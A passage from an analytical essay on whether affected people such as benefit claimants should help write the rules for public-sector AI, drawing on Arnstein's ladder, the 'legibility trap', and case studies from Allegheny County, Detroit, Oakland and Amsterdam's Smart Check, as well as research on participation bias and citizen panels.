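The objection about resources is harder for advocates of coproduction to dismiss, because it rests on their own values. Wielinga and Buijsman quote Himmelreich's observation that the most marginalised people lack "the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to organise effectively. A single parent who works nights will be subject to the rules but probably won't be in a drafting group that meets on ten evenings.

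Himmelreich's conclusion is milder than his title suggests. He still wants to make AI more democratic, but by improving the democratic quality of administration rather than adding participation. For the benefits assistant, that might mean publishing the specification, naming the official responsible for it and having a council committee vote on it.

### Replies to Himmelreich

Wielinga and Buijsman argue that government systems meet Himmelreich's own conditions because they are coercive as well as influential. This is true, but Himmelreich can accept it, because he claims that the coercion comes from the institution and that existing institutions already provide a way to control it. The disagreement is therefore about whether that control covers the text of a specification.

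Wielinga and Buijsman answer that point better, arguing that laws on AI leave "considerable space for choices" that matter to the people affected. They imagine a law that permits generative AI only if its output carries a watermark. Such a law would not show that the public had voted to let companies replace translators with watermarked AI. A law can also fail the people it governs if legislators did not consider their needs. But Wielinga and Buijsman accept that, at least in principle, no further democratic decision is needed where a democratically legitimate law explicitly allows or forbids something.

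Their positive case rests on how people in authority should treat others. Those affected should have a voice and decision-makers should take it seriously, even if the resulting system works no better. Wielinga and Buijsman stop short of asking claimants to help write the specification, because they worry about exploiting people who supply their knowledge mainly for an agency's benefit. They recommend paying participants and involving them more in the governance of AI than in its design, since governance transfers control to them and demands less labour than design. They add that many people on unemployment benefits cannot work and so may be unable to take part, and that agencies need other ways to represent those people. Their reply to Himmelreich therefore supports giving claimants control over the drafters more than it supports making claimants do the drafting.

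Maas and Moreno Inglés answer the point about coercion differently. They argue that AI coerces people because medicine, finance and the courts have adopted it so widely that nobody can opt out. This is a loose use of the word, since most people can't opt out of electricity or banking either, and few would conclude that they should write the technical rules for them. The argument fits a benefits claimant better, because she depends on a single agency and may have no way to reach it except through AI. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree that participation is costly and do not want to involve everyone, but they think representative groups are worth the expense.

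Mushkani points out that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and argues that they should compare the cost of participation with the cost of repairing a harmful system and the trust it destroyed. The comparison is reasonable, but he offers no figures for it, and for a cheap chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, participation might well cost more than repair. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they regard as misconceptions, but they allow that democratising AI may have drawbacks and note that people still disagree about what the phrase means.

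### What the statute leaves open

The law probably settles only part of the case of the woman who cleaned for cash. A statute might require claimants to declare all income by a deadline, which would rule out any instruction to help her hide the money. Data-protection law may also require the city to tell her who can read what she types. But neither is likely to specify whether the first sentence should mention the transcript or the duty to declare, so both the official's draft and the claimant's could be lawful.

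This seriously limits the argument from statute. The law can exclude some specifications, but it leaves open the point on which the official and the claimant disagree. It provides a floor that many different rules can meet. If a legislature enacted the opening sentences itself, it would have to amend the statute whenever the wording confused people. Someone therefore has to exercise discretion, and the statute gives an official no more guidance than a claimant on the order of two sentences.

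Defenders of expert drafting can still argue that the legislature gave this discretion to the agency and not to a panel. That is a fair point about who must approve the text, but it does not show that officials will use the discretion well, which depends partly on who they are. Drafters tend to come from a narrow set of professions, and companies have gained influence over technical standards partly by supplying the experts who write them. People with similar educations and jobs may also agree on a rule without noticing that others would find it strange.

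### A narrow cultural profile

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tried to measure whether a model trained on a developer's constitution has a narrow set of values. Pourdavood took 55 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes, and put each one to Claude Sonnet 4 five times. He chose questions on which countries differ most, covering subjects such as religion, gender, tolerance and political authority, and compared the model's answers with data from up to 90 countries.

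Claude's answers were most similar to Germany's, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 would be a perfect match), followed by those of the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th, at 0.77, and Libya last, at 0.28. Pourdavood also found that on 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position was outside the range of national averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10, the maximum, while the highest national average was 9.02.

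The claim that Claude goes beyond every human population is less dramatic than it sounds, because a national average can reach 10 only if every respondent answers 10, whereas a single respondent can easily do so. Many Germans presumably gave the same answer as Claude. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scale may exaggerate the gap, and that his choice of divisive questions limits the findings to such topics. The correlations are less affected by the problem with averages, and they suggest that Claude has a northern European and English-speaking outlook.

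He then rewrote the questions as requests for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family asks what to do after his son comes out as gay. Adding a sentence that placed the user in one of 12 countries barely changed the position the advice implied. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, about half of what researchers conventionally call small. When the position did shift, it moved towards the named country's values 60% of the time.

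It is much less clear that the constitution caused this profile. Pourdavood tested no models from other developers, and he notes that the training data and other parts of the process may have contributed. Claude Sonnet 4 also came out before Anthropic published the 2026 constitution, so the results are limited evidence about that text. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models on constitutions written by different groups and ask them the same questions.

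Anthropic's own research is further evidence that a model's values depend on more than what its drafters wrote. *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analysed about 310,000 conversations in 20 languages, adjusting for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and most towards rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic did not deliberately choose these differences, and the constitution does not specify how values should vary between languages. The study measured tendencies such as warmth and caution, not positions on divorce or the death penalty, so it does not contradict Pourdavood.

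A public agency may buy a model with a cultural outlook that neither its officials nor its claimants chose. The agency's own specification might correct some of this. Pourdavood used only a sentence about the user's country, and he suggests that richer instructions, such as a description of local norms, could have a larger effect.

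## The case against participation without binding power

Many critics of participation want claimants to have more power. They object to workshops and hearings whose results an agency can ignore, because the agency can then say it consulted people while carrying on as planned. If these critics are right, a city that asks claimants to help write the benefits assistant's rules but keeps the final say may leave them worse off than if officials had written the rules alone. The claimants might change nothing and still appear to have agreed to the rules.

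### From Arnstein's ladder to AI

Sherry Arnstein made the classic version of this criticism in 1969, during disputes over urban renewal in American cities. She ranked forms of participation on a ladder of eight rungs. Manipulation and therapy are at the bottom, followed by informing, consultation and placation, then partnership, delegated power and citizen control. On the middle rungs, people can speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that technology designers later turned the ladder into a guide for rating their own projects and lost Arnstein's political point, that community control requires authority independent of the institution.

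They describe a similar loss in participatory design, the practice of designing technology together with its users. It began in Scandinavia as a way to give workers power over the technology they used. The UTOPIA project, for example, produced a legal agreement that was backed by a trade union and did not depend on the employer's goodwill. When researchers brought the practice to North America, they kept the design methods but not the union backing.

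Research on AI has produced the same complaint. Pandey and Saxena cite work by Sloane and colleagues, and *Power to the People?* by Birhane and colleagues, as evidence that participation can legitimate decisions that communities never had the power to contest. They also cite Delgado and colleagues, whose 2023 survey of more than 80 papers found that most projects used people as informants or as proxies for others. The survey suggests that consultation is the norm in published projects, but it doesn't show that consultation achieves nothing, since an informant can still change a design.

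### How the legibility trap works

Maas and Moreno Inglés think participation lacks "teeth" and want legal arrangements to supply them. Pandey and Saxena reply that even a legal duty to consult can fail, because of what they call the legibility trap. They take "legibility" from James Scott, who used it to describe how states simplify social life into standard categories so that officials can administer it. An agency simplifies participation in the same way when it turns a meeting into an attendance count, a table of coded comments or a compliance report.

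The trap requires three conditions. The agency can account only for what it has recorded. Someone has fixed the categories for recording, for instance in a procurement document or a reporting template, before anyone speaks. The input most able to restrain the agency, such as a demand not to use the system at all, fits none of those categories. The trap can arise even when everyone acts in good faith, and a more skilful facilitator can't fix it.

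Writing a behavioural specification could easily create such a trap. The city's template for the benefits assistant would have room for comments on tone, wording and referrals. But a claimant might want the agency to stop reading conversations, or think the city should hire more advisers instead. A specification can't do either, so staff could honestly file both remarks under "other comments". Objections like these may be common. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

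To look for the trap in practice, Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents about three American systems, including contracts, ordinances, evaluations and some texts by community groups. They coded each document in five categories:

- Voice representation: whether community members appear in direct quotation, in paraphrase, as a statistic or not at all.
- Input language: the words for what people contributed, such as "feedback", "opposition" or "refusal".
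- Decision language: the words that justify the agency's decision, such as "data-driven".
- Structural position: where the community's views appear, for example in an appendix or as a precondition for action.
- Absence markers: claims that people made elsewhere and that the official document leaves out.

They illustrate the method with a passage from an FAQ published by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county wrote that community engagement had been a priority and that it had sought input through various meetings, including six about the project. The county is the subject of the sentences, no family is quoted, and the passage gives the number of meetings but not what anyone said at them.

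### Allegheny County and Detroit

In August 2016 Allegheny County began using a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline. The county held a competitive procurement and commissioned an outside ethical review and two evaluations. But the "key external stakeholders" it consulted early on were department staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which the families appear as participants.

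Other researchers had spoken to affected families and recorded the objection that such tools treat poverty as a sign of maltreatment. The official documents do not show that the county considered this objection. The ethical reviewers focused on accuracy and found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate tool.

Professionals did protect families to some extent. Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which the county took up reports about Black and white children, and that staff reduced it to 9%. But the staff were correcting individual scores, not deciding whether poverty should count towards them.

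In Detroit, people affected by police facial recognition were able to speak before the city council voted on it. From 2017 the police added the technology to a camera programme called Project Green Light, under a contract signed without public input or council approval. When the council considered extending the contract in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty told it that Detroit was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and Councilmember James Tate explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council had reduced a charge about racial surveillance to one preference among several, which the others could then outweigh.

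This case is less clear than Allegheny's. Petty addressed an elected council that could have ended the contract, and her side lost the vote. A defender of expert drafting under law could reasonably call that democratic control. The ordinance the council passed afterwards, in 2021, is better evidence for the critics. It required a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology, except in "exigent circumstances". The police would define these circumstances, and the council would approve the exceptions in closed session.

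After years of organising, Petty said she was "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena treat this as a sign of a separate harm, in which people who speak repeatedly and get no substantive answer lose their capacity for political action. One organiser's remark is weak evidence for such a general claim. The harm is plausible, though, and an agency could reduce it by responding to the substance of what people say.

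### Oakland's commission

Residents of Oakland, California, won more formal influence than those of Allegheny County, which consulted people and then reported having done so. After Oakland residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016. Under a later ordinance, the city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and determining that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safeguarded.

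Pandey and Saxena draw four conditions for effective participation from this case:

1. The law contains a power to refuse, written before any particular consultation begins.
2. A body outside the agency, and legally independent of it, holds the agency to account.
3. The agency has to justify the technology, so residents don't have to prove that it is harmful.
4. The agency accounts for its use of the technology every year.

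They think other places could adopt these conditions without Oakland's history of organising, because civil liberties groups circulate a model law. Twenty-five jurisdictions had passed some version of it by 2021. Saxena and colleagues credit such laws with slowing police purchases, but give no figures.

But the power to refuse belongs to the council. ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* describes the law as requiring approval by both the commission and the council, but the wording that Pandey and Saxena cite requires the council only to consider the commission's recommendation. The difference mattered in late 2025, when the police wanted a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety for 290 licence-plate cameras and 40 new cameras that can turn and zoom.

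The commission voted 4–2 against the plan in October. In November more than 100 people signed up to address the council's public safety committee, most of them opposed, and the committee split 2–2. Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025) reported that the tie would keep the proposal from the full council. But another committee sent it there, and the council approved it 7–1 in December. According to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025), two members proposed further safeguards against sharing data outside the state and a schedule of five independent audits before the vote.

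The objections may well have produced those safeguards, but the commission did not have binding power. Oakland's elected council has a duty to hear an independent body first. This arrangement is closer to the better administration Himmelreich wants than to the top of Arnstein's ladder.

The city has also been accused of breaking its own rules. In a 2021 lawsuit, the group Secure Justice alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had unlawfully withheld documents requested by the commission, which had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff to pursue the requests. In November 2025 the commission's former chair, Brian Hofer, sued separately, alleging that the police had failed to follow their guidelines for keeping licence-plate data from agencies outside California. A police lieutenant told councillors that the department had blocked those agencies' access.

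Some of the commission's work is more routine. According to draft minutes from April, the police were to add a statement about policy violations to a report on one surveillance tool, and the commission considered a motion to send the report to the council with a favourable recommendation (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026).

### How far the three cases support the argument

Pandey and Saxena chose the cases to show the trap in different forms. That is a sensible way to develop a theory, but measuring how often agencies filter out unwelcome input would take a sample of ordinary projects. The single partial success had all four conditions present, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Pandey and Saxena name no technology that Oakland's commission or council refused under the ordinance, so their evidence that the ordinance restrains the city is mostly its wording.

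Two researchers coded all the documents and settled disagreements by discussion. They reported no reliability statistics, which they consider unsuitable for interpretive work, though they propose them for future studies. The disagreements were mostly about how to distinguish input language from absence markers. This is a concern because the argument depends heavily on what the documents leave out.

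The choice of documents creates further problems. The method requires one community-produced text per case, but none of the eight Allegheny documents is labelled as one, and the objection about poverty comes from a study outside the set. Vaithianathan, who co-wrote that study, was also lead author on the county's report about developing the tool, so at least one developer knew about the objection. For Detroit, the exchange between Petty and Tate comes from a report by the radio station WDET, and a journalist's choice of quotations is weak evidence of how a council's own records change what people say.

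The theory is also hard to disprove. When Oakland's law works, Pandey and Saxena count it as a partial escape, and when the police withhold documents, they conclude that the trap has moved. Yet they recommend that agencies publicly document dissent and demands not to deploy a system. If that would help, agencies can widen their categories, and the trap is less rigid than the theory implies.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

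One case from outside the United States is Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for investigation. It scored 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the real errors.

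In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate". The project team removed age and some other variables and continued.

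In its first tests, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The team adjusted the weights in the training data until that gap had largely closed, then ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that in the pilot the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Investigations mostly increased, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable about performance, reporting fewer false positives, but it calls the analysis of bias inconclusive.

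Early that November, Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, recommended ending the project. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped it because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. He told the city council afterwards that he would have struggled to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The council endorsed his decision the following April.

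The recipients' objection did not stop Smart Check; the city ran the pilot a year after receiving it. The immediate cause of the project's cancellation was a failed test for bias. The team had expected the project to be cancelled if they couldn't correct the bias, and it would probably have continued if the pilot had gone well. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* adds that political pressure was mounting.

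According to the city's account, councillors' concerns reflected those of the recipients. That is weak evidence of the recipients' influence, because Dutch politicians had another reason to fear a biased fraud model. The government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

Amsterdam's records only partly support the legibility trap. The city's account plainly reports the advice to stop, so agencies can evidently record a refusal. But another overview on openresearch.amsterdam says the same body provided "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry has headings for impact assessments, human intervention and risk management, but does not mention the recipients' objection. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists more equal treatment among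 the model's advantages.

The Participation Council did not last much longer than the pilot. In January 2024 the city council repealed the ordinance it was based on, and Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) explained that an evaluation had found the system was not working properly. The notice does not mention Smart Check, and nothing suggests retaliation, but the repeal shows how easily a city can remove an advisory body that depends on it, as Oakland's commission also does through a city ordinance.

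A veto in March 2022 would have spared applicants the pilot and saved some of the roughly €500,000 the city spent. It would also have left the screening to caseworkers, who, according to the city's analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A veto would not have fixed this existing process, which the Participation Council had always considered discriminatory, as Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told reporters.

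### What a counterexample would need

Pandey and Saxena say that a single case could prove them wrong. In it, good co-design with no outside legal power behind it would have to give a community "genuine" accountability over an AI system that a public agency was already using. They found no such case in the literature they reviewed.

Smart Check doesn't qualify. Although the recipients had no power to compel the city, they got it to remove age from the model, which was a real concession. But the city overruled them on whether to proceed and never took the model beyond a pilot. Sitra's Finnish rulebook doesn't qualify either, because the project had no agency partner to deploy it. An experiment in Indonesian villages suggests that satisfying participants would not be enough, since direct votes there left people more satisfied but led to much the same projects.

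A convincing counterexample would involve a system in daily use and a demand that the agency had resisted. Suppose claimants asked the city to stop letting fraud investigators read the benefits assistant's conversations, and no law required the city to agree. If the city agreed, kept the restriction when a new manager wanted access restored, and let claimants check that it was being followed, Pandey and Saxena would have to revise their argument. They do not define "genuine" accountability, so researchers should decide what counts as genuine before looking for examples. Otherwise a sceptic could attribute any success to fear of the press or of a lawsuit.

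Such cases may also be hard to find, because an agency that gives way early faces no lawsuit or angry hearing and probably attracts little press coverage.

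## Who takes part, and whose views go missing

Giving a citizens' body binding power over the benefits assistant would do little for claimants if hardly any of them sat on it. Most measurements of participation bias come from public meetings and complaint lines rather than groups that write rules, so they are an indirect guide to who would help draft a specification. But they show how large the bias can be and when it shrinks.

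### Public meetings

Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019), in *Who Participates in Local Government?*, used the minutes of planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017 to identify everyone who spoke about projects of more than one home. They matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the voter register. The speakers were 59 on average, about eight years older than other voters, and 43% of them were women, compared with 51% of other voters. They had voted in about half of elections, while other voters had voted in about a quarter. In Arlington, the one town where the researchers checked property records, renters made up 39% of the population but only 22% of the speakers.

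The speakers differed from the public more in their opinions than in their ages. About 63% of comments opposed the proposed housing and under 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 56% of voters in these places chose to keep a state law that lets some developers of affordable housing bypass local zoning. Part of this gap probably exists because the referendum and the comments addressed different questions, since a voter can sincerely support affordable housing and still object to the building next door. But the gap is very large, and in every town fewer than half of the comments were favourable.

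Age and sex helped predict who came to the meetings but not who opposed the housing, so a meeting with a representative mix of ages and sexes would probably have been hostile too. Einstein and colleagues attribute the opposition to incentives. Neighbours expect traffic and noise, while the benefits of more housing are spread thinly, partly among people who live elsewhere. The law adds to the imbalance by requiring towns to send notices to the owners of nearby land.

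So these meetings give the neighbours a lot of influence and the future tenants very little, though both groups are affected. Like the neighbours, benefit claimants bear concentrated burdens and have a strong reason to turn up, but many of them, like the tenants, have little money and few contacts at city hall.

A much larger study found a similar mix of speakers but different opinions. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities and matched over 100,000 appearances by speakers to voter records. About one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a meeting in a given year. Speakers were four years older than other registered voters, and 62% of speakers were white, compared with 46% of other registered voters. About a quarter of speakers appeared more than once, and they made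 62% of all appearances. Comments on land use, however, slightly favoured development, although they include comments from developers speaking for their own projects. An unrepresentative group can evidently lean either way, so a city can't infer the direction of the bias from the speakers' ages.

Meetings with more items on social equity drew speakers who were younger, less white and more often female. That is mildly encouraging for a drafting group on benefits. But both studies compare speakers only with registered voters, so they can't show how many unregistered residents stayed away.

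### Complaints and service requests

Many American cities run a "311" line that residents use to report potholes, missed rubbish collections and similar problems. Researchers treat these reports as a simple form of coproduction, and the records show which neighbourhoods they come from.

Clark, Brudney and Jang (2013), in *Coproduction of Government Services and the New Information Technology*, compared a year of requests from 537 small areas of Boston. They concluded that the system gave little cause for concern about race, with the possible exception of Hispanic residents. That conclusion is reasonable for total requests but understates the differences between channels. Their estimates imply that an area with only Black residents would make about 26% more requests by phone than a similar white area, and about 55% fewer through the website. They call such differences minor because they read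 the model's coefficients as numbers of requests, when this kind of model estimates proportional changes. An agency that recruited claimants only through its website could miss people who would have answered the phone.

Clark and colleagues also suggest that smartphones may help poorer residents take part. The evidence is weak, because the estimate for the poorest group is not statistically significant and richer groups show similar increases.

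A low number of complaints could also mean that an area has few problems. To separate the two explanations, Kontokosta and Hong (2020), in *Bias in smart city governance*, compared complaints about streets in Kansas City with inspectors' ratings of the roads. They divided the city into squares 500 metres wide and estimated how many complaints each should produce:

E = u × L × H × (100 − S) / 100

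S is the average road score from 0 to 100, L is the length of the streets, H is the number of properties, and u is the citywide average of complaints per mile per property. The reporting rate is the number of actual complaints divided by E. A rate below 1 means that residents complain less than expected given the state of their roads.

Areas that complained too little by this measure were 55% Black, with a median income of about $36,000, while areas that complained too much were 80% white, with a median income of about $77,000. Residents of the areas that complained too little had worse roads and were less satisfied with them. The complaints they did make were mostly about dangerous or neglected property, which Kontokosta and Hong interpret as residents putting the most serious problems first.

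They then simulated how the city would distribute about 1,660 pothole repairs. If repairs followed complaints, the poorest quarter of neighbourhoods would get 413 and the richest 401. If repairs followed the inspectors' scores, the poorest would get 543 and the richest 319. A city that treated complaints as a measure of need could therefore give poorer neighbourhoods too few repairs, and an agency that revised its assistant only when users complained would run the same risk of overlooking need. The study does not show that Kansas City favoured its wealthiest residents, because its actual repairs per mile were lowest in the richest quarter.

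### When disadvantaged residents report more

Xu and Tang (2020), in *Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide*, studied 3,515 households in Tallahassee, Florida, after Hurricane Michael cut off power across the city in 2018. The odds of reporting the power cut through the city's app were 2.3 times as high for minority households as for white ones. Smart meters recorded when each home got its electricity back. Among households that made no report, minority households waited about 11% longer than white ones, but among those that did report, they waited about 14% less.

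Xu and Tang think minority residents reported more because they had greater need and fewer other ways to get the city's attention. Clark and Brudney also found signs in surveys of San Francisco residents that new channels may reduce differences in access. Neither result shows that the technology itself closed a gap. Households in Tallahassee chose whether to report, and those that did may have differed from those that didn't in ways the researchers could not measure.

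Power-cut reporting in Tallahassee is good evidence that disadvantaged people will take part when it is easy and useful to them. A report takes a minute, may get the power back sooner and carries no obvious risk. Drafting rules for a benefits assistant may be neither easy nor useful for participants, because it takes several evenings and mostly helps other people. A claimant may also worry about telling the agency how claimants handle cash earnings.

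### Choosing a panel by lottery

Randomly chosen panels, often called citizens' assemblies, avoid relying on whoever turns up. Organisers invite a random sample of people, then hold a second lottery among those willing to serve. If this lottery is stratified, they set quotas so that the panel matches the population on characteristics such as age and sex.

The quotas are necessary because some groups accept invitations more often than others. Suppose the city writes to 10,000 residents, of whom 500 are claimants. If 2% of the claimants and 4% of the other residents accept, 10 claimants and 380 others volunteer. Claimants were 5% of those invited but are only 2.6% of the volunteers. A panel of 40 that matches the population needs two claimants, so each claimant who volunteers has a one-in-five chance of selection, compared with one in ten for the other volunteers.

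Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues address this conflict between a representative panel and equal chances for individuals in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021). When several quotas overlap, a poorly designed method could give some volunteers a much lower chance of selection than others. Their algorithm meets the quotas while keeping the chances as equal as possible. Organisers had used it for more than 40 assemblies by 2021. In data from ten assemblies, they found that it produced substantially fairer chances than the previous best method.

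The algorithm can only choose among people who volunteered. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a sceptical commentary, says that the pool of volunteers is usually very unrepresentative and that quotas only "supposedly" compensate. This doubt is reasonable, because the two claimants on the panel would fill the quota but might trust the agency more than the 490 who did not accept. Quotas for age, sex or claimant status would not reveal that difference. At the Boston meetings, for example, the characteristics that a quota could have balanced did not explain people's opinions.

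Work on AI provides some evidence of the same problem. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that some of the ten teams OpenAI funded found online recruits were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behaved. The risk also applies to online exercises such as Sitra's dialogue and to AI companies' surveys. Organisers could add a quota for attitudes to AI, but they would first need to know the population's attitudes.

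### Two accurate panels with opposite results

Even a perfect lottery leaves open which population the panel should match. Suppose again that claimants are 5% of residents, and that the city proposes a rule under which the assistant must open with the duty to declare whenever a user mentions earnings. Only 20% of claimants support the rule, compared with 73% of other residents. If panel members vote as their groups do and c is the claimants' share of the panel, then:

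Support = 20% × c + 73% × (1 − c)

| Panel | Claimants per 1,000 members | Support for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants join at half the rate of others | 26 | 71.6% |
| Panel matches the city's population | 50 | 70.4% |
| Claimants hold half the seats | 500 | 46.5% |

Correcting the unequal turnout nearly doubles the number of claimants but lowers support for the rule by just over one percentage point. Claimants would need over 43% of the seats to defeat it. A panel that matches the city represents the public accurately, while a panel with half its seats reserved for claimants gives the people affected more weight than their share of the population would. A city needs to choose between these aims before it can judge whether its panel is biased.

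Turnout matters more if members listen to each other. A panel of 40 drawn from the uncorrected pool without quotas would include no claimants about 35% of the time. Such a panel might never hear that a frightened user may close the chat after the first sentence. One or two claimants could raise that point and perhaps change some votes, so turnout is worth correcting even where it has little direct effect on the count.

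Giving claimants half the seats means someone must decide who counts as affected. Besides current claimants, people who gave up on a claim, or never made one because they feared a penalty, have a stake in what the assistant tells them. The city must also decide in advance whether the officials' existing text stays in force if claimants defeat the rule, because the assistant will still need an opening sentence.

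### Remedies for unequal turnout

Making meetings easier to attend is the remedy with the best evidence, but the results are disappointing. After the pandemic, Californian cities ended remote public comment at different times, often for administrative reasons such as an expired software contract. Martin and Venugopal used these differences in timing to estimate that ending remote access reduced the number of speakers by 1.8 per meeting, compared with a pre-pandemic average of about 16, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. They found no clear change in the overall mix of speakers. After remote access ended, the average age of speakers fell in cities where they had been older and rose where they had been younger, so remote access may help different people in different places.

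An evening on a panel may mean a lost shift or a childcare bill, and joining by video doesn't remove those costs. Payment can help cover them, and it is fair to offer whether or not it changes who comes. There is little evidence that it does. One of OpenAI's grant teams built a platform to pay African artists and designers for their contributions, but OpenAI reports no comparison with unpaid recruitment. A fee might also count as income and reduce claimants' benefits, which the city would have to resolve before sending the invitations.

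Reserved seats guarantee that some claimants are present, which encouragement alone can't do. Benefit recipients with a formal place on Amsterdam's Participation Council were able to put an unwelcome view of Smart Check on record, although the city overruled the council's advice. The claimants who fill such seats aren't necessarily typical, since someone who enjoys committee work may be quite unusual.

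Weighting counts the answers of under-represented people more heavily. When Kontokosta and Hong reweighted Kansas City's complaints by each area's reporting rate, the number of simulated repairs going to the poorest quarter rose from 413 to 626. Road scores alone would have given it 543, so weighting can overcorrect. The method also depended on inspectors' ratings, and no inspector can rate how well a sentence about earnings serves claimants. In the example above, the city could count each of the 26 claimants about twice. But the sample is so small that their measured support could easily be 15 points too high or too low, and doubling their votes would not make that measurement more reliable. Weighting is also of little use in a drafting session, because counting a claimant's vote twice doesn't supply the arguments that absent claimants would have made.

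Outreach through trusted groups seems the most promising way to reach people who would ignore a letter from the benefits office. Tallahassee advertised its app during earlier storms and sent staff into low-income neighbourhoods to explain it. Officials told Xu and Tang that these visits had made residents more willing to use the app. But the officials were judging their own city's work, and the study did not compare neighbourhoods with and without visits. A city could ask an independent advice centre to invite claimants, although the centre would influence which claimants came.

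### The narrowness of expert teams

A citizens' panel with too few claimants may still include more of them than the team of officials who would otherwise write the rules. If the city picked eight residents at random, there would be a 66% chance that none was a claimant. For a drafting team of eight officials, the chance is probably higher, because officials have jobs and salaries. Critics who reject a panel because only 2.6% of its members are claimants should apply the same standard to the drafting team.

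The views heard at public meetings can also be narrowly professional. Many of the speakers around Boston cited their training in law, engineering or architecture, and one man had commissioned his own traffic study. An open call for people to help write AI rules might similarly attract software developers and retired lawyers, whose outlook could be close to the officials' own.

But an unrepresentative team can still write rules that reflect a wider range of views, since officials can commission a proper survey of claimants. In Massachusetts, an official who applied the affordable-housing law would have been closer to the voters' expressed view than the people at the meetings were. Open participation can therefore represent the public less well than expert drafting does. It is harder to argue that experts represent claimants better than claimants do, unless the claimants who volunteer are very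 unusual.

### What would settle the point

A benefits agency could find out how much the people who join a drafting group differ from those who decline, because it has a list of its current claimants. An independent researcher would first ask a random sample of them what the assistant should tell someone who mentions cash earnings, without sharing their answers with the agency. Some months later, the agency would invite the same people to join the group. Each person would be randomly assigned to receive an ordinary letter, an offer of payment, or a call from an advice centre. The researcher could then compare the earlier answers of those who joined and those who declined, and see which invitation produced the smallest difference. The comparison would still miss people who ignored both the survey and the invitation, as well as those who never claimed.

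The officials who would otherwise write the specification should also predict the survey's results. If their predictions are closer to the claimants' answers than the volunteers' views are, the city has a good reason to prefer a survey and an expert draft to an open call. If the volunteers' views are closer, participation bias is a poor reason to leave claimants out.

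## Who can steer the result: elites, organised interests and organisers

A drafting group could be perfectly representative of the city's claimants and still write rules that serve other people's interests. A few well-connected members might dominate it, an outside organisation might fund some of them, or the staff who run it might determine the outcome by how they define the task. Officials who write a specification alone face similar pressures, so evidence of capture counts against coproduction only if expert drafting is less prone to it.

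### Local elites

Elite capture happens when local leaders or other influential people turn a participatory process to their own benefit. *Localizing Development* (Mansuri and Rao, 2013) reviewed almost 500 studies of participatory development and decentralisation for the World Bank, which had put almost $85 billion into such work over a decade. Participants tended to be richer, better educated, better connected and more often male than non-participants. Poor people often gained less, because spending usually followed the preferences of elites. Capture was worse in remote, poor or very unequal places.

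The review also includes a few studies that are more favourable to coproduction. They compared infrastructure that communities managed with similar projects that government departments ran, and found better construction in the community projects, which suggests less corruption. However, the agencies behind the community projects supervised them closely.

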